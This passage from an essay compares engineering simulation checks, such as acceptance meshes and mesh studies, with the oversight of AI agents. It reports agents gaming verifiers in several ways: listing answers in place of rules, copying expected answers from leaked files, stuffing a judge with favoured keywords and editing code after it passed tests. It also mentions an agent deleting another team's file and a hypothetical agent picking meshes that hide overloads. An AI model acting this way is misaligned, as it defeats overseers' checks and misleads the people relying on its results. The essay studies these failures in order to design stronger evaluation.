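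Exploiting a mesh may take many runs, however, because the agent has to find one that gives a wrong result and still passes. An agent trying to finish quickly might submit its first coarse result instead. Some agents are also honest about their shortcomings when they know the standard. In Frochte and Schmidt's experiment, once the instructions included a threshold, agents reported that their models fell short of it.

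An agent's intent would be hard to establish even with a complete record of its runs. Suppose an agent uses two cells for the hanging bracket, gets 75 MPa and reports that the stress is below the 80 MPa limit. It may have chosen that mesh because the result passed, to save computing time or out of ignorance, but the bracket is overloaded in each case.

An experiment could still measure whether agents choose different meshes when they can tell if a part passes. Two groups of agents would simulate the same set of parts with the same computing budget, but only one group would know the stress limits. The evaluator would log every run and solve each part again on a much finer mesh. If the agents that knew the limits more often settled on meshes that wrongly put a part's stress below its limit, then knowing the limits affected their choice, whether or not they intended to deceive. Until someone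 runs such a test, an evaluator can determine whether an agent had the means to manipulate the mesh, but not how likely it was to do so.

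## Which simulation practices carry over to the oversight of AI agents?

Several simulation practices carry over well to AI agents: recomputing a result independently, testing on problems with known answers, tying evidence to an exact version, and checking more carefully when more is at stake. Mesh refinement carries over poorly because its error estimates depend on a known rate of convergence, and tests of an agent's work have no such rate. An agent can also learn what the check rewards, a problem that engineers rarely face.

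### Hidden tests as an acceptance mesh

Hidden tests, which the evaluator writes and runs out of the agent's reach, are the counterpart of recomputing a result on an acceptance mesh. They expose errors by testing cases that the agent's own checks left out, as the midpoints did in the ripple example.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test for logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes some trains and states which of them go east. The model has to find a rule, such as "trains with a red car go east." Some models instead listed the answers, such as "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west." A list like this passes any check that only compares directions for the given trains. The test therefore renames the trains and cars, keeps their colors and other features the same, and checks the same answer again. A real rule still works on the renamed puzzle, but a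 list fails because it refers to names that no longer exist.

The GPT-4 models never took this shortcut, but the GPT-5 models did, and more thinking made it more common. GPT-5 mini took it 0 times at low reasoning effort, 32 times at medium and 84 times at high.

With an acceptance mesh, the evaluator computes the reference value by solving the specified equations, so nobody has to know the answer in advance. This is an advantage over hidden tests, for which someone has to supply the right output or a way to recognize it.

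The tests also have to stay hidden from the agents. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes agents that reviewed contracts in a workspace where old result files contained the expected answers. The agents found the files, copied the answers and passed all 47 cases. Without access to files, the same system passed 32.

### Planted faults and impossible cases

The counterpart of code verification is giving an agent tasks that someone has already solved, or planting faults and counting how many it finds.

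In *CFD Forge*, Oza, Johnson and Barati Farimani (2026) compared a language model with fixed numerical checks as the judge of whether a flow simulation is acceptable. They altered the record of a sound simulation in 18 ways, for example by marking the solver as unfinished. When the language model judged alone, the data it received included the altered entry in 13 of the 18 cases. It accepted 12 of those 13 in all three repeats. When fixed numerical checks made the decision, the system accepted none of the 18.

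The two set-ups had different instructions, and the experiment used only one small, fast model, so a stronger one might judge better. But a fixed rule with no language model reached the same verdicts as the full system, which suggests that this decision didn't need a language model. Fixed checks can also be wrong. In one session, a check misclassified a routine start-up message as a fatal error and stopped a healthy run.

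Wahi also found that cases no honest agent can pass can reveal copied answers. One contract case mistakenly required the agent to flag an ordinary period as a fatal violation, and the agents that had copied the answers passed it. Wahi now includes such cases deliberately, so that a perfect score triggers an audit.

Planted faults are less thorough than a manufactured solution because they cover only the kinds of fault that someone thought of, while a manufactured solution can exercise every term in the equations and expose unanticipated mistakes. In the experiment with coder and tester agents, planted faults were also apparently easier to catch than the models' own mistakes.

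Passing a check is also weaker evidence about an agent's next task. Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, compare a research agent to a laboratory analyzer, which technicians validate against reference standards and then use without rechecking it every time. That works because the analyzer always does the same job, whereas a research agent gets a different task with every call.

### Harder tests have no order of convergence

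Giving an agent harder and more varied tests is the counterpart of refining a mesh. It can reveal new failures, but an evaluator can't extrapolate from the results. For the hanging bracket, three crude meshes were enough to find the true peak stress, because halving the cell size halves the error. No theory gives the rate at which an agent's failures change as its tasks get harder.

The logic puzzles show how misleading the easier tests can be. The models took 498 shortcuts across 20 levels of difficulty, but only 40 of these were in the first ten levels. An evaluator who stopped at level ten would have missed 92% of the shortcuts.

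Random testing can bound an agent's failure rate, but showing that the rate is very low takes many tests. If an agent fails on a share p of tasks, its chance of passing n random tasks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. It therefore takes about 3,000 passes in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, and three million to show that it is below one in a million. For similar reasons, Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing can't establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. The bound also assumes that the tests resemble the real tasks and that the agent behaves the same way on both.

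### Tying evidence to an exact version

A mesh study is evidence only for the program, mesh and settings that the engineer used. An evaluator can check for later changes by recording a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the file does. In CFD Forge, a program copies the numerical settings for each type of flow from a fixed recipe and checks their hash. A similar check would have caught the agents described earlier that edited their finite element code after it had passed its tests.

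This works well for files an agent delivers, but less well for the agent itself, whose behavior also depends on its instructions, its tools, what it has read, and chance. When Oza and colleagues showed their model the same flawed nozzle simulation five times, it accepted the result twice, even though they had set the model's randomness to zero. An evaluator can therefore certify a particular output, but can't assume that the same version of the model will behave the same way next time.

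### Scaling the effort to the risk

Simulation standards call for more checking when a decision depends heavily on the simulation and a mistake would do serious harm. Both considerations also apply to an agent's output, and some laws already reflect them. Lotz and Wenzel point out that the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and that in clinical pathology a pathologist must validate an AI system's output before anyone uses it.

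But whereas a simulation can do harm only through the decisions people base on it, an agent can also do harm while it is working, like the one that deleted another team's file to free up storage. An evaluator should therefore also consider what the agent can access, even if its answer matters little.

### When an agent learns from the check

For a given problem and program, discretization error depends on the mesh and doesn't change when someone measures it, but an agent's errors can change if it gets feedback and tries again.

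Suppose an evaluator always checks the ripple example at the midpoints 0.05, 0.15 and so on, and tells the agent the largest error after each attempt. The ripple A sin(10πx) fails this check, but the faster ripple A sin(20πx) passes because it is zero at the midpoints as well as at the original eleven points. An agent that keeps whatever scores best could end up with this faster ripple without learning where the evaluator's points are. The evaluator can prevent this by drawing new random points for each attempt.

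Wahi saw the same thing happen with a language model as the judge. An automatic optimizer found keywords that the judge favored and added them to every explanation. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the system was no better at finding defects. The judge had a similar problem after its own tuning. It matched the reference scores exactly on 80% of a small sample of code directories, but on only 51.9% of the full set.

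The usual defense is to set aside some test cases that the agent never sees. Wahi did this with 19 of the 100 cases in the largest test suite. After tuning, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the other 81 cases and by 10.5 on the 19. Wahi takes the close match as evidence of real improvement, but the gain on the 19 was only two cases. Most of the other suites were so small that they had four to eight cases set aside, or none.

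Many tasks also have no governing equations. Anyone can put a computed stress field into the equations and see whether it balances the load, but no equation determines whether a literature review is correct. Lotz and Wenzel report that when current models search the web, roughly a quarter to a half of their citations are to real sources that fit the topic but don't support the specific claim. They suggest linking each step of an agent's work to a named source so that a person can check the steps separately.

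### Does an agent need control of the mesh?

Engineers might object that an agent can't work efficiently without control of the mesh, because the best mesh depends on the solution. Adaptive refinement is based on this dependence. The program solves the problem on a coarse mesh, estimates the error in each cell, splits the cells with the largest estimates, and repeats until the estimated error is small enough.

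Splitting only the cells that cause most of the error can require far fewer cells than splitting them all. On the plate with the hole, whose true peak stress is 100 MPa, nearly all the error came from 40 of the 1,000 cells. The table compares splitting every cell with splitting only those at the hole. It leaves out the few extra cells that would join the fine and coarse regions.

| Cells split in each round | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
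|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 cells, 108.0 MPa | 4,000 cells, 102.0 MPa | 16,000 cells, 100.5 MPa |
| Only those at the hole | 1,000 cells, 108.0 MPa | 1,120 cells, 102.1 MPa | 1,600 cells, 100.6 MPa |

Adaptive refinement reaches almost the same accuracy with a tenth of the cells, which is a good reason to let the agent choose its working mesh. It doesn't justify letting the agent choose the acceptance mesh, because if the error estimate misses the hole, the program never splits the cells there and stops with a wrong answer. The refinement also isn't uniform, so the usual formulas for a mesh study don't apply.

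Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to train mesh policies, which are rules for changing a mesh. According to Oza and colleagues, one such system, MeshDQN, coarsens a mesh while preserving a target quantity. How far anyone can trust a policy like this depends on what its reward is measured against. If the reward compares each result with the one from the starting mesh, a policy that starts from the 1,000-cell plate can receive the full reward by getting 108 MPa with fewer cells. A reward based on a much finer mesh would penalize the 8% error, but it requires computing those fine solutions during training. Rewarding a small error estimate takes less computation, but the policy may learn to shrink the estimate without reducing the error.

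Helff and colleagues showed that this choice matters by training two identical language models on their logic puzzles. The model rewarded by the original check increasingly learned to list the answers, while the one rewarded by the check on renamed puzzles didn't develop the habit.

CFD Forge lets its model propose refining the mesh, but a separate program approves or rejects the proposal and limits how much the mesh can change.

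### Dividing the rights in a stress calculation

For the plate with the hole, the agent and the evaluator could divide the decisions like this:

| Decision | Who makes it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Shape, material, load, quantity of interest and tolerance | Evaluator | Fixed before the agent's first run |
| Working mesh, solver settings and number of runs | Agent | Free choice within the computing budget |
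| Acceptance mesh | Evaluator | Built from the specification, not from the agent's model |
| Acceptance run and comparison | Evaluator | On a computer where the agent can't change anything |
| Feedback | Evaluator | Pass or fail, for a limited number of submissions |

Let Q_w be the agent's result on the working mesh, Q_a the evaluator's result on the acceptance mesh, and Q the exact value. Then

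|Q_w − Q| ≤ |Q_w − Q_a| + |Q_a − Q|

The evaluator can calculate the gap between the two results directly and estimate the acceptance mesh's error with a mesh study. Suppose the tolerance is 2 MPa. The evaluator solves the plate on uniform meshes of 4,000 and 16,000 cells and gets 102 and 100.5 MPa. Assuming second-order convergence and using Roache's safety factor of 3 for two-mesh studies, the error band on the finer mesh is 1.5 MPa.

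The agent in the earlier example refined the mesh everywhere except at the hole and reported 107.9 MPa with a GCI of 0.01%. Its result differs from the evaluator's by 7.4 MPa, so the total is 8.9 MPa and the evaluator rejects it. If another agent used adaptive refinement and reported 100.6 MPa, its result would differ by 0.1 MPa, and the total of 1.6 MPa would pass. The evaluator doesn't need to see either agent's mesh or error estimate. To guarantee its verdict, it would need a certificate instead of a GCI.

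Before a run, someone has to set a tolerance for how much the answer can change between meshes. In one CFD Forge session, a user asked whether a result depended on the mesh. The model refined the mesh from 4,032 to 16,128 cells. Both solutions passed their checks, and the model proposed accepting the result. The system blocked this because nobody had set a tolerance.

Finer acceptance meshes soon require much more computation. Halving the cell width in three dimensions produces eight times as many cells. Impact simulations often use explicit time steps, which calculate each new state directly from the previous one. These calculations become unstable if the step is too long for the cell size, so halving the cell width also means halving the step. With eight times as many cells and twice as many steps, the computation grows about 16-fold.

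Suppose an agent tries 200 designs for a phone case in a simulated drop test, and each run takes one unit of computing. For the final design, the evaluator runs one simulation at the agent's cell width and another at half that width. Together they take 17 units, or 8.5% of what the agent used. Halving the width again would take another 256 units, more than all of the agent's runs combined. Checking all 200 designs at half the agent's width would take 3,200 units. A thorough check is therefore practical for the final design but not for every design the agent tried. The agent also shouldn't be able to run simulations on the acceptance mesh, or its search might find a design that scores well only on that mesh.

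### Programs and models that fail together

An acceptance run that uses the agent's solver will repeat any mistake in that solver. A second solver helps only with mistakes that the two don't share, and shared mistakes are more common than engineers once assumed.

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

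Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. Yet on some inputs eight of them failed together. Even if every program had failed on 1% of the inputs, which is worse than any of them did, independent failures would have given only about a one in 5,000 chance of finding even one such input in a million tests. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make the same mistakes there. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts they had found most difficult.

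Some supporters of multi-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson published a reply. Later work by Hatton, cited in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), found that using several versions can improve reliability even when their failures aren't independent.

Language models share mistakes too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten AI judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, choose the better of two responses. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. In general, n judges with an average correlation ρ are equivalent to roughly n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, so these ten were equivalent to about 3.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

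Using more accurate models doesn't solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time. But they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and by the same formula they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, which would favor mixing developers. But Hossain and colleagues found almost no such difference among the frontier models they tested, with a correlation of 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

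Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six frontier models made the judges' errors more independent, raising the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The accuracy of a majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%. An evaluator therefore can't choose a panel by independence alone, and needs some cases with known answers to measure each panel's accuracy.

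An evaluator can often learn more from a different kind of check, such as the hand calculation for the Sleipner wall, than from another opinion.

### A proof that nobody has to read

Computer-checked proofs take this division of rights furthest. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Mathematicians still confirmed within a day that it was correct.

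They could do this because they only had to trust the statement and the programs that checked the proof. The statement is two lines long, and experts had already examined the definitions it uses from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that volunteers put the statement in a separate file and used two tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Several checkers then examined an exported copy of the proof, which couldn't run code that might interfere with them.

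*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) provides hashes of the exported files so that others can confirm they have the same files. The export was 62 gigabytes, but the fastest checker took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer. Five days after the original release, another team at Anthropic posted a version with about 76,000 lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the new version's theorem statements were identical to the originals and that all six checkers accepted it. The team could rewrite the whole proof without changing what the evaluators had to trust, like an agent that can freely choose its working mesh.

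The checkers themselves can have bugs. In July 2026, a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture passed both Lean's official checker and an independent one. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the proof, produced with AI assistance, exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each checker. The independent checker's developers had already fixed their bug, but the disproof was checked with an older version.

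In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that the official one had missed. Soon afterwards, a search with a cybersecurity AI found more mistakes in the official checker, and de Moura reports that the independent checker caught all of them.

Lean now comes with four additional checkers. Claude wrote one of them, along with a proof that it is consistent, under close human supervision (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Breitner, who supervised that work, has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to (2026, *Riemann con leche*).

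The statement can also be wrong, and no proof checker can detect that. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it allows zeros, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Buzzard also found that the Lean code OpenAI released with 290 AI-generated theorems didn't state the paper's main result in about 38 cases.

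Some statements are also too long to check at a glance. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a major theorem, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked a central part of them. Simulation specifications are easier to check because they can be short, as the one for Dovelos's heart-catheter problem was. But nobody knows how to write a complete specification for a request such as "make this website easier to use."
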